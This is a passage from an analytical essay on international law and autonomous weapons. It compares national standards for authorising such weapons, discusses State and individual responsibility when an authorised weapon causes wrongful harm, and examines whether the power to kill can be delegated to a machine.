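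The word "completely" weakens a ban on weapons completely outside human control. Such a ban might require its supporters to give up very little, because hardly any army would want a weapon that chose its own objectives. If a colonel launches a weapon with a signed order and then cannot influence it at all, the weapon is arguably still inside the chain of command. France's second prohibition, on weapons whose effects people cannot limit, anticipate and control as the law requires, may cover this weapon. But that prohibition depends on control, so the colonel's signed order does not help to decide whether it applies.

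The drone that learned from its own flights is harder to classify. It changed its programme and nobody validated the change, so on a literal reading it was fully autonomous and France would ban it. Its manufacturer might reply that when engineers validated the learning method beforehand, they also validated everything the drone later learned. If that argument succeeds, almost no learning weapon would count as fully autonomous. France could block this argument by requiring people to validate each change, which would rule out weapons that learn in flight.

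If a weapon breaks out of its framework because its design allows it to change the framework unaided, it is a prohibited type and nobody should have launched it. If it does so because of a malfunction, France's paper points to the responsibility of the State and the human chain of command, but does not specify which member of that chain would be accountable.

### The British formula

In a 2022 policy on AI, Britain's Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting limits on its operation in advance. In Boardman and McNeish's paper, the ministry's own laboratory justified advance limits on practical grounds, because jamming and speed often make supervision impossible.

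Article 36 has criticised the phrase for lacking content, and the criticism seems fair. The phrase does not specify who must be involved, in which decision, or how much that person must know. In the tractor case, officers chose the road and the two hours, so they were clearly involved. But two British officers could disagree about whether that involvement was appropriate on a road that farmers use, without either of them misreading the policy.

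The ministry could fairly reply that circumstances vary. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea needs less attention from its crew than a drone over a town, and a single rule would be too strict for the gun or too lax for the drone. The American directive uses an equally flexible word, "appropriate", but it gives named officials the job of deciding what the word means for each weapon and lists what they must verify first. The British formula does not assign that decision to anyone. British commanders work under orders and rules of engagement, but these do not depend on the formula.

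The Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva now uses similar wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This is slightly better than the British phrase, because somebody can be involved in an attack without exercising judgement or control.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) mention the Geneva wording but argue for moving away from control altogether. They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They expect that as robots become more capable and numerous, people will command them as officers command soldiers.

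Their model is mission command, a leadership style that goes back to the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted. A commander sets out an operation's purpose and intended result, decides how much risk to accept, and leaves subordinates to work out the details. Hepworth and colleagues list four functions: establishing the intent, determining roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. Brigade's order covered at least three of these, and observers on the road did some of the monitoring.

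Australian military doctrine lists responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership as the five elements of command. Command in this sense overlaps heavily with authorised power but is broader, because authorised power does not require leadership. The same doctrine defines control as "the authority exercised by a commander over part of the activities of subordinate organisations". An Australian officer who hears "control" may therefore already be thinking of authority, and some of the disagreement over whether to use "command" or "control" is only about wording.

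Mission command is hard to apply to autonomous weapons mainly because it depends on subordinates who understand what an order is for. Soldiers make exceptions that nobody wrote down, as for the farmer on the tractor, and a lieutenant ordered to stop reinforcements will also notice if they arrive in buses. Doctrine calls this disciplined initiative and builds it on mutual trust. Hepworth and colleagues compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do, and for several principles their answer is "Yes and No", depending on the context. Rules and constraints carry over to a drone fairly well, but initiative carries over badly, at least for a weapon that works from a target profile. Commanders could safely leave out the details because their subordinates had that initiative.

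If a machine under such command exceeds its limits, the commander remains accountable, because doctrine treats accountability as part of command. This can be harsh on someone who commands fifty drones without knowing how any of them was built.

### Consent in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, looks for a way to give commanders that knowledge before they deploy the weapon. Some systems, such as countermeasures against missiles, act too fast for people to follow. Others, such as an underwater vehicle crossing an ocean at a few knots, act so slowly that attention drifts. Swarms do too many things at once for a person to follow. In each case, a supervisor may be present but have no useful part in the decision.

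In medicine, patients can write an advance care directive while they are well, usually after talking to doctors and family. It records what treatment they would want or refuse, and takes effect only if they become unable to decide for themselves, for instance after a severe stroke. Devitt bases the advance control directive on this model, in roughly these steps.

1. Commanders work with the system throughout its development and training, in simulations, exercises and trials, until they know how it behaves.
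2. The simulations run at a human pace. Engineers slow down a fast system so that people can go through each of its decisions, and speed up a slow one.
3. A group of people with the necessary authority choose which actions the system may take in future. They consult experts and are under no time pressure.
4. They write these actions and their limits into an explicit agreement, probably linked to the rules of engagement.
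5. If something goes wrong, a legal review compares what happened with the agreement.

Before anyone signs an authorisation, the people involved should be confident that the system can identify legitimate targets and that humans will be held accountable for deploying it. For example, a ship's captain might watch the missile defence system respond to a simulated attack, slowed to a twentieth of real speed. If the captain saw it turn towards an airliner in the last second, they might then forbid its use near civilian air routes.

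This addresses one of the main weaknesses of authorised power, that permission does not give an officer knowledge, by requiring the officer to acquire that knowledge before granting permission. Devitt offers only a method and leaves the legal requirements and operational limits to be worked out for each weapon. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough, and concedes that an agreement may not explain emergent behaviour that nobody expected.

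A commander's decision differs from a patient's consent in several ways. A patient's consent carries so much weight because it concerns the patient's own body, whereas a commander decides about the bodies of other people, such as the farmer on the tractor, who agreed to nothing. Calling the commander's decision "consent" makes it sound more like a private choice than it is. The decision is an authorisation. Its force comes from the commander's office, and the law limits it however carefully the commander thought about it.

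A doctor also has to judge whether the patient's document still applies before following it. In England, an advance refusal of treatment does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to think that something the patient did not anticipate has happened and would have changed the decision. For example, a new drug might have made the illness curable. No one makes this judgement for a drone over a road, so it will carry out its directive even in circumstances the signatories never imagined, unless they also specified how it should recognise such circumstances and stop.

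Unlike the disease covered by a patient's advance directive, an enemy can also adapt to the directive given to a drone. An enemy who works out what the drone may attack can disguise tanks as something it ignores, or place a decoy beside a school. A directive written in peacetime could become dangerous within weeks of the first fighting, and would need frequent revision when the people responsible had little time for it.

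Finally, a medical directive is for patients who cannot decide, whereas the commander of a slow underwater vehicle can still decide, even if they must first be woken. Devitt describes a surveillance vessel, the Bluebottle, that hands over to a remote operator when it needs help to avoid a collision. Where there is a working link and time to use it, waking the commander is better than relying on instructions they signed in advance.

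### Permissions inside permissions

The five approaches differ most in what they authorise and in what follows when a weapon goes beyond it.

| | Who authorises | What | When | If limits are exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US directive** | Three senior officials | A type of weapon, for certain missions, targets and surroundings | Before development and again before fielding | The weapon must stop or ask; no penalty for people in the directive |
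| **French proposal** | The military command | Tasks within a framework of time, place and objectives | After assessing the situation, and before any substantial change | State and chain of command responsible; weapons able to change their own framework banned |
| **British formula** | Not specified | Not specified | During use or in advance | Not specified |
| **Meaningful human command** | The commander | A mission, through intent and constraints | Before the mission, with monitoring during it | The commander stays accountable |
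| **Advance control directive** | People with authority, advised by experts | A set of future actions | Before deployment | Legal review against the agreement |

An army could combine several of these. The American directive partly does this by requiring senior regional commanders to use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, training and approval. An order for a particular flight must therefore stay within the approval for that type of weapon. If the three officials had approved the drone only for open desert, the brigade could not properly send it down a farm road.

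For that to work, the limits on a weapon's approved use have to reach the people who order and operate it. A staff officer writing an order at brigade headquarters is unlikely to have read the papers on which officials in Washington based their approval, and may not be allowed to. Somebody has to turn "approved for open desert" into a line in the operator's manual or a software lock, and update it after every new review. Otherwise, a valid order can call for using the drone in conditions its approval does not cover, with nobody in a position to notice.

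## Who answers when an authorised weapon does wrong

When an authorised weapon destroys something it should not have, the State that launched it is the easiest party to hold responsible. Individuals are much harder to hold responsible, because criminal courts usually need proof of what somebody knew or intended. A standard of authorised power would link every use of force to a named person. But that person might know less about the weapon than an engineer or official not named in the order.

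### The State

The rules on when a State is responsible come from articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding custom. A State commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Nobody normally has to prove that an official meant harm, and the breach need not cause damage. Four of the articles on attribution matter here.

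- **Article 4** covers State organs of every rank. Armed forces are organs, so a private who launches a drone acts for the State as much as a general does.
- **Article 5** covers bodies outside the State that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A company with legal power to run a base's air defences would probably qualify when it fires them. A company that only sells the guns would not.
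- **Article 7** covers organs and empowered bodies that exceed their authority or disobey instructions while acting in an official capacity.
- **Article 8** covers private people who act on a State's instructions or under its direction or control.

In wars between States, Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes each party responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", including acts against orders, and liable to pay compensation if the case demands it. The article makes no exception for acts soldiers commit in a private capacity, and lawyers disagree about whether to read one into it.

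An older case shows that the rule on disobedience can cover even crimes that officers commit for money. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen named Caire, failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that came with it.

All these rules concern human conduct, so they are hard to apply when a machine selects the target. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, looks for the human conduct that contributed to the violation. If an operator really controls the system, the operator's conduct is enough. If the weapon works alone once switched on, the relevant conduct is that of the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits. Some operators formally approve each target but have no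 real chance to assess it, like the officer who approved 200 addresses without opening the files. Boutin thinks it is safer in such cases to base attribution on the conduct of the people who chose to use the system. Attribution therefore tends to move up the chain of command, towards those who authorise the weapon's use.

Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) objects that the law of State responsibility does not require a causal link between a person's conduct and the harm. The objection seems right, and it matters because a government could otherwise argue that its operator had too little influence over a strike for the State to be responsible. But both the post and Boutin would hold a State responsible for breaches involving any weapon that exists today. They differ over future machines that might act beyond all human control. The post claims that Boutin would not hold the State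 responsible in that case, which is not quite accurate. Boutin suggests that one could treat such a machine as the State's agent under Article 8, but dislikes the implication that it would be a legal subject.

Even when a State is responsible for a violation, there is no guarantee that anyone will hold it to account. *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (Zigane, 2026) explains that States owe the basic rules of humanitarian law to the whole international community, so any State may invoke a breach, even if its own citizens were unharmed. Other States may also respond with lawful measures, such as suspending arms exports. Zigane concedes that alliances and the money in the arms trade make them reluctant to do so. The family of the farmer on the tractor would usually depend on some government to take up their claim, or on a voluntary payment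 made without admitting liability.

### When the weapon leaves its limits

Suppose the brigade's drone had flown past the mill, where its permission ended, and attacked someone. The government might argue that it never authorised an attack beyond the mill.

If the company commander sent the drone past the mill against orders, that argument fails under Article 7. If the commander obeyed and the drone strayed by itself, Article 7 does not apply, because no person exceeded any authority. Verfassungsblog points out that the article can apply only to the commander who approved the weapon's use, not to the machine. The launch is still attributable to the State under Article 4, because its armed forces carried it out. In both cases, limiting the weapon's authority does not limit which acts count as the State's.

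The limit can still affect whether the State broke a rule. A drone that shuts down at the edge of its permitted area is evidence that the army took precautions. If the army wrote the limit into the order but never built it into the drone, and knew that drones of this type often strayed, the limit is evidence against the army.

Written limits protect a State more when the people using the weapon are outside its armed forces. A State that gives lawful instructions to a private group is not generally responsible if the group carries them out unlawfully. If a ministry hires a militia to watch a border with armed drones, and the militia bombs a market, the ministry can point to its instructions. That defence fails if the ministry had effective control of the operation. A standard based on written permissions could therefore give governments a reason to hand their autonomous weapons to outside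 groups under narrow mandates.

### Control over armed groups

"Effective control" comes from a case about the contras, rebels whom the United States funded, trained and armed in the 1980s as they fought the government of Nicaragua. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not in general for the contras' abuses. To hold it responsible for those abuses, the court would have needed proof from Nicaragua that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they took place.

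In 1999 the appeals judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. They thought "overall control" of an armed group was enough, which meant a State had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, not just pay for and equip it. The judges needed to know whether the war in Bosnia was international so they could apply the right rules to one man's trial. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept its own stricter test for State responsibility.

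Zigane prefers the overall control test for armed groups that use AI weapons, because opaque algorithms make it extremely hard to prove that a State directed a particular violation. This practical concern is fair, but it may overstate the obstacle. The stricter test concerns control of the operation, so a State that ran it could not escape responsibility merely because a machine picked the target.

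Both tests concern the relationship between a State and people who might be acting for themselves, and Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons". A drone needs no such test because it has no aims of its own and belongs to whoever uses it. A State could have effective control of a militia whose drones nobody can recall, or no control over rebels who steer theirs perfectly. Diplomats who write "effective control" into a rule on autonomous weapons should therefore specify that they mean control of the machine.

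A State that arms another State is responsible under Article 16 for helping with a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the supplier committed it. The Commission's commentary adds that the supplier must intend to help the wrongful act happen. Zigane thinks that American aid to Israel meets these conditions, partly because the aid is meant to support Israel's military operations. But a State can intend to support a military campaign without intending to support its violations, and a supplier of autonomous weapons would surely argue this.

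### Convicting a person

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or, in wars between States, against civilian objects. A person who orders such a crime is liable along with the person who carries it out, provided the crime is at least attempted. The Statute also covers people who commit a crime "through another person". A weapon is not a person, so an officer who deliberately sends a drone into a school commits the crime directly.

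A case against the user of an autonomous weapon would usually fail on the mental element. Under Article 30, a person must by default act with intent and knowledge. They intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. In 2009, judges in the case of the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba decided that accepting a risk was not enough. An officer who thought a weapon had a one-in-ten chance of hitting a hospital, and launched it hoping it would not, might therefore escape conviction. The Yugoslav tribunal, by contrast, accepted recklessness as enough for attacks on civilians in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. National courts may also be able to try lesser offences, such as negligent killing or dereliction of duty.

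Superior responsibility seems to avoid the problem. Article 28 makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if three conditions hold.

1. The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.
2. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crimes or about to do so.
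3. The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to have the authorities investigate them.

"Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, and it would fit the company commander, who perhaps should have known that the drone could mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle. But the article requires a crime by somebody else, and a drone cannot commit one. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) explains that such machines, rather like the human immune system, have functional states but no intentions. The commander therefore had no crime to prevent and no offender to report for prosecution. A court that applied the article anyway would be convicting the commander of a war crime for carelessness with equipment, a much more serious charge than the facts support. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*,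 warns governments against stretching the term "command responsibility" beyond its meaning in criminal law.

The article still applies to the people around the weapon. If operators knowingly and repeatedly sent drones against civilian houses, and their colonel ignored reports of the attacks, the colonel would be liable in the usual way.

### The radar at the port

Suppose that, in a war between two States, a major authorises a loitering munition like Israel's Harpy to attack enemy air-defence radars. The permission covers a square of coast 20 kilometres across, from 02:00 to 04:00. A sergeant launches the munition. At 03:10 it destroys the radar of a port that only ferries and fishing boats use, and kills the technician on duty. A private company designed the munition, and an official at the defence ministry approved it after a legal review.

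Who is liable depends on why it happened. The table gives the likely result for each of four causes.

| Cause | Major | Sergeant | Designer | Reviewing official | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The major wanted to close the port** | War crime | War crime if the sergeant knew | None | None | Responsible |
| **The port's radar resembled an enemy one** | None if the checks were sound | None | None if the tests were sound | None if the review was sound | Disputed |
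| **The munition lost its way and left the square** | None, unless the major knew the danger | None | Depends on the tests | Depends on the review | Probably responsible |
| **The ministry knew of a design fault** | None if nobody passed on the warning | None | Little if the company warned the ministry | Discipline, perhaps a national prosecution | Responsible |

In the first case, the major knows that there are no enemy radars in the square. Nobody has the power to authorise an attack on a civilian port, so the permission is invalid, even though the order may look impeccable, with an area, a period and a lawful description of the target. The sergeant can plead superior orders only if he or she was legally bound to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. A sergeant who reads "enemy air-defence radars" would have little reason for suspicion.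 The State would be responsible under Article 7 even if divisional headquarters had banned all attacks near the port.

A small change to the facts makes the major much harder to convict. Suppose there were enemy radars nearby and the major did not bother to look at the map of civilian ones. The State has broken the duty to take precautions, but the major did not know that the munition would hit the port. A court that follows the Bemba judges would probably acquit.

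#### A mistake inside the square

In the second case, the port had replaced its radar a week earlier, and the new one happened to transmit pulses like those in the munition's target profile. The major checked a list of civilian transmitters, but the list was ten days old and did not include the new radar.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, discusses a similar mistake. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach a military base, carrying machetes for protection. The base's automatic defence system flags them as a threat. The commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska argues that an honest and reasonable mistake like this, made after every feasible precaution, does not breach the rule of distinction. Pacholska cites a 2005 decision of the Eritrea-Ethiopia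 Claims Commission and a 2017 ruling of the English High Court, both of which connect the rule with intentional attacks. Other lawyers think the commander's belief is irrelevant to whether the State breached the rule. Pacholska admits there is little case law either way.

If Pacholska is right, nobody would be responsible for the villagers' deaths, not even the State. But this gap in responsibility would exist even without a machine, since the sentries could have made the same mistake on their own.

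Kgomosotho resists treating a machine's error as a mistake. In law, a mistake excuses someone only if a reasonable commander could have made it in good faith, and a machine has neither reason nor good faith. That is true of the munition, but the major also believed that only enemy radars in the square would match the profile. A court can still ask whether that belief was reasonable, given that the list was ten days old and the coast was full of ports.

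Pacholska's other version of the story, in which the defence system fires at the villagers without waiting for anyone to confirm the threat, is closer to the munition case. Pacholska considers this a clear breach because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target, and holds that the State answers for it through the commander who deployed the system. In the munition case, too, nobody looked at the port's radar before the munition dived. The State would have to show that checking the list before launch was the best verification feasible, which would be difficult if it also had a munition with a camera.

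#### A munition that loses its way

In the third case, enemy jamming blocks the satellite signal, and the munition drifts over a port 30 kilometres outside the square and strikes there. No person exceeds the permission, but it does not cover this strike.

The State would probably plead *force majeure*, which excuses a breach if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the State's control made it materially impossible to comply. According to Pacholska, lawyers usually accept this plea for a simple mechanical malfunction, such as a rudder that snaps without warning. But Article 23 excludes the plea if the State's conduct contributed to the situation or the State had assumed the risk. Jamming is so common in modern war that a State could hardly call it unforeseen, and an army that relies on satellite navigation near an enemy with jammers has arguably assumed the risk. Even if the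 plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the State must compensate for the loss.

To find an individual at fault, investigators would have to find out who decided what the munition does when it can no longer determine its position. That might be an engineer who left out a self-destruct timer, or an official who never asked about one. If the major ignored a warning about jamming in the munition's manual, the major would be at fault.

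#### A fault that somebody knew about

In the last case, the company's engineers found during trials that the munition misidentifies one common make of civilian radar as an enemy model, and they told the ministry. A repair would have taken a year, so the official approved the munition anyway. The manual contained no warning, and the major followed every instruction in it.

The official is the most blameworthy person in the story but would be hard to convict of a war crime. The official knew of a general danger but had never heard of this port. Aiding a war crime under the Rome Statute requires acting for the purpose of making the crime easier to commit, and nobody else committed a war crime for the official to aid. The official could still face military or civil service discipline, or prosecution under national laws on negligent killing.

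Telling the government about a weapon's dangers may protect the company that makes it. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v United Technologies*, protects military contractors from some lawsuits over design faults if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. An engineer's report can therefore shift responsibility to the ministry, where it remains if the official does nothing.

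Of the four cases, this one is the worst for the State after the deliberate attack. The official and the major are both organs of the State, so the major's innocence does not help the government. Boutin argues that a State can breach its obligations when it develops or buys a weapon, well before anyone fires it. The duty to review new weapons and the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law both apply then, and "wilful blindness" is no excuse. On this view, the ministry may have broken the law on the day it bought the munition.

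### The one who signed and the one who knew

Under authorised power, an investigator would turn to the major in all four cases. The investigation should start there because the major can explain what the attack was for and what information was available. It should then look beyond the major, unless the major wanted to close the port or ignored a known danger.

Meaningful human control leads more quickly than authorised power to the official who hid the fault. Its supporters would ask whether the major could predict what the munition would do. The major could not, so they would then ask who withheld the necessary information. Article 36's version of the standard helps here because it also holds the organisation behind the weapon accountable.

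Meaningful human control works less well as a standard for the deliberate attack. The major knew exactly what the munition would hit and chose the time and place, so the attack could pass a test of meaningful human control and still be a war crime. It would fail a test of authorised power, because the major had no power to order it. When the munition drifts out of the square, both standards show that something has gone wrong, but neither identifies anyone who did wrong. For the mistake inside the square, the result under both standards depends on how good the major's checks were, at least if the permission required checks.

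Neither standard creates an offence by itself. Another rule would have to set the consequences of finding that the major lacked control or exceeded a permission, and the current rules mostly hold the State responsible.

### Whether a name closes the gap

Naming a person on every order would not close the responsibility gap if that person could not have foreseen the harm. It would only make the major what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The risk is greatest with complex weapons, because the major cannot realistically inspect the munition's inner workings and has to trust the manual.

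Pacholska sees the same danger in State responsibility. If a State's liability depends on a commander's wrongful conduct, Pacholska argues, the commander would have to face disciplinary or even criminal charges. This seems unfair if the weapon passed its legal review, was very hard to understand and malfunctioned in the kind of situation it had been tested for. Pacholska therefore suggests that the law might treat future weapons that can rewrite their own rules as agents of the State, so that their conduct counts directly as the State's. Pacholska acknowledges that this would be new law.

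But the premise is too strong. A State can be responsible without anyone being guilty, because the rules on State responsibility do not normally require individual fault. A tribunal could find that the attack on the port broke the law and order the State to pay, while the army decides that the major does not deserve punishment. Pacholska's worry is better understood as political, since a ministry facing an embarrassing claim may find it convenient to court-martial a major.

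The danger shrinks if different people can answer for an attack in different ways. The major should have to explain the decision to an inquiry every time, even after an innocent mistake. The State should pay compensation. Punishment should be reserved for people who knew about the risk or failed to do something they could fairly have been expected to do. Signing the order then commits the major to explaining the decision, but does not imply that the major foresaw everything.

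This still leaves the technician's family without compensation if the State's mistake was reasonable and therefore lawful. Strict liability would help them, because a State would owe compensation for harm from its autonomous weapons whether or not it had broken any rule. Boutin thinks States should discuss this, and notes that it would need new law. Space law offers a precedent. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada relied partly on a treaty that imposes strict liability for such damage, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. Strict liability is harder to apply in war, because the law of war accepts some civilian harm. A State might also go back to shelling the coast if it had to pay for every mistake by an autonomous munition but not for reasonable mistakes by its gunners.

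### Shared responsibility, assigned early

It may be a mistake to look for one guilty person. Miller describes a strike in which a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies close-up pictures and confirms it, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Miller calls this a joint action because each person does their part for a shared end. In Miller's view, each is morally responsible for the death, jointly with the others. The army may still decide that only the commander is officially accountable.

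This account fits the port case less well. The engineers, the official and the major shared the aim of destroying enemy radars, but not of destroying the port's. Miller's treatment of unpredictable weapons fits better. Leaders who deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that its effects are unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm that follows. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. On this basis, the official would bear a large share and the major none. The engineers would perhaps bear a small share, since they reported the fault but their company went on selling the munition.

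Joint moral responsibility is not a criminal charge, and people who share it can always blame each other. Miller proposes redesigning jobs so that their holders have clear duties in advance. For example, the ministry could appoint a safety officer who must report every known fault to every unit within 24 hours. If the major never received the warning, the safety officer would have failed in a specific duty, and nobody would need to prove that the officer foresaw a technician's death in a particular port. Such a duty creates a new responsibility rather than revealing who was already to blame, which is more useful for preventing the next attack.

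Conn and co-authors proposed in 2025 to assign responsibility early in a system's life. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) gives a reason to do so, which is that well before a weapon is ready for use, organisations decide what it is for, how much risk is acceptable and which tasks to leave to the machine. For the munition, somebody at an early meeting may have accepted that one attack in fifty would hit the wrong kind of radar. If that person had been required to sign for the figure, they might have asked how many civilian radars there are on a typical coast.

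Early assignment has the same weakness as control by design, because the people at that meeting knew nothing about the port. Some of them may have retired or changed jobs by the time of the attack. Their signatures would be most useful in a claim against the State, which remains answerable after its officials leave, because they would show what the ministry knew and when. But the family would first have to see the papers, and ministries usually keep weapons tests secret.

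## Whether the power to kill can be delegated to a machine

Some lawyers and philosophers think that no authorisation could make an autonomous weapon acceptable, however early it was given and however much the person giving it knew. On this view, only people can hold the power to kill, so an order that leaves the choice of target to a machine is defective whoever gives it. If that is right, authorised power cannot work as a standard for these weapons, because even a competent officer cannot grant that power to a machine.

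The argument is easiest to assess as three premises, which come from different writers:

1. People who use a State's power to kill must exercise discretion in each case.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot exercise discretion, and the people who programmed and launched it exercised theirs too early.
3. Authority to kill can pass only to somebody who is able to judge each case and answer for it.

If the first two are true, using the weapon breaches a duty. The third adds that permission from above cannot cure the breach.

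### War as a kind of government

The first premise comes mainly from *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, by Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), two law professors at Israeli universities. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (Lieblich, 2016) summarises their case for diplomats in Geneva. Lieblich and Benvenisti borrow the idea of discretion from administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. For example, an official who can grant or refuse a licence must consider each application and may not decide in advance to refuse them all.

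It is odd to apply this to war, and Lieblich admits that older law would not have allowed it. Under the Union army's code in the American Civil War, an enemy's citizens were expected to suffer the hardships of war along with their government. But in most wars now, a strong State fights an armed group, often where no working government protects the inhabitants. The attacking State then decides the fate of individuals much as a government does, so Lieblich infers that it owes them some of what a government owes. Additional Protocol I already requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which Lieblich reads as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the moment before pulling the trigger.

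Lieblich gives two reasons for the duty. Considering a person's own case shows them respect, and officials who cannot foresee complicated situations make better decisions over time if they can keep adjusting.

He also asks whether States may do to foreigners what they would not do to their own citizens. A 1995 European directive gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. But the directive did not apply to defence or State security, so it gave European citizens no protection from automated decisions in war, which weakens the comparison.

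The premise is strongest for civilians and people whose status is in doubt, and much weaker for soldiers, whom the law has traditionally allowed an enemy to attack because they are soldiers. Lieblich replies that the moral reason for attacking soldiers is that they are presumed to be a threat, so somebody must still notice when one has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Some lawyers would go further and require capture where possible, but Lieblich concedes that this may not yet be the law. Lieblich also thinks battlefields with only soldiers on them are too rare to matter. That may be true on land, but it is not rare for a warship to shoot down missiles over open sea.

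Even in peacetime, the duty of discretion allows officials to follow rules. Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, where a ministry refused investment grants for items that cost less than £25. A company that had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders at about £20 each received no grant for them. The House of Lords upheld the policy because a ministry may have a rule as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say. A target profile is also a rule, but nobody was on the road to listen to the farmer on the tractor, who would have had something new to say.

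### When the decision comes too early

The usual reply to the second premise is that people do exercise discretion over an autonomous weapon in advance, when programmers write its rules and commanders decide to launch it. Lieblich attributes this reply to Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*.

Lieblich thinks the programmers' judgement illustrates the problem, because officials who decide everything beforehand leave themselves no discretion later, which he calls "bound discretion". He also objects to relying on the commander's judgement. A commander who cannot predict what the weapon will do has not decided what it does, but if the commander can predict it exactly, Lieblich thinks the weapon must be too simple to meet the law's complex standards. If somebody can adjust the weapon up to the last minute, it may not be autonomous. Programming the weapon to freeze when a situation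 becomes too complex would not help either, because recognising complexity takes discretion.

The second half of the dilemma is unconvincing because a simple weapon does not have to apply the law's standards by itself if its user has chosen a setting where simple criteria are good enough. The captain who checks the sky before switching on the ship's gun knows fairly well what it will shoot at, which is a reason to accept the weapon.

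Plenty of older weapons and practices also fix the decision early, so they are a good test of the premise.

Nobody can call back an artillery shell, but Lieblich answers that circumstances hardly ever change in the short time before it lands. A cruise missile, however, can fly for more than an hour, and lawyers generally accept its use against a fixed military target, so the delay cannot be the whole objection. The brigade's drone is harder to defend than the missile because nobody considered the particular vehicle on the road, as somebody did with the building the missile will hit.

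Mines are a harder case for Lieblich, who accepts that his argument applies to them and suggests that they may be indiscriminate precisely because they bind discretion. Existing law, however, contains no general rule against fixing the decision in advance. The 1997 treaty bans only anti-personnel mines, and armies may still lay anti-vehicle mines within certain restrictions, even though these explode under any heavy enough vehicle. Lieblich adds that a sensible commander knows that mines cannot judge targets and limits their use, but may leave that judgment to a weapon that seems capable of it. It is plausible that commanders would rely on such a weapon, but the millions of unmapped mines that armies have left behind cast doubt on the claim that commanders limit their use of mines.

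Standing orders raise the most awkward problem, because armies issue orders partly so that soldiers will not weigh every case afresh. Bassok (2016) explains in *Missing in Action* that a soldier must obey a lawful order and refuse a manifestly unlawful one. A sentry ordered to fire on anyone who crosses a wire at night has far less discretion than an official who issues licences.

Still, the sentry has some discretion. In October 1956 an Israeli commander ordered border police to shoot anyone found outdoors after a curfew in several Arab villages. At Kafr Qasim they killed nearly fifty people, most of whom were coming home from work and had not heard about the curfew. The court that tried the killers said a manifestly unlawful order is marked as if by a black flag flying above it. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same order but let people go home, whereas a machine programmed with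 it would have fired in every village.

Bassok distinguishes two ways a soldier can recognise a clearly illegal order: by reasoning about its legality or by being revolted by it. The two can lead to different answers once lawyers have approved the order. Between 2002 and 2005, Israeli soldiers had Palestinian residents go to a suspect's house and tell the suspect to come out. Military lawyers had cleared the procedure, so a soldier who reasoned about its legality would have gone along with it until Israel's Supreme Court ruled it unlawful. A soldier who was disgusted at using a neighbour in this way might have refused. Authorised power relies on the same sort of legal approval, so it needs people who may balk at what has been approved. However, Bassok thinks that revulsion depends a good deal on seeing the victims directly, and a person who flies a drone from another country has already lost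 much of that direct contact.

The second premise also depends on technology. Lieblich limits it to weapons that run on predetermined algorithms and cannot reflect on their own reasoning as people do. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, consider a future machine that could refuse a manifestly unlawful order. Such a machine, if it worked, would have refused the order that police carried out at Kafr Qasim. A drone that learns in flight does not fit the premise well either, since no programmer fixed in advance what it would learn. Lieblich could answer that such a drone is worse, because no person has ever exercised discretion over its new behaviour.

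### Passing authority down the chain

The third premise comes from the philosopher Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues for a moral and legal duty not to give a machine the authority or ability to start using lethal force unless a human has judged that use legitimate. The duty would bind individuals and States, in peace and in war, and apply to each use of force.

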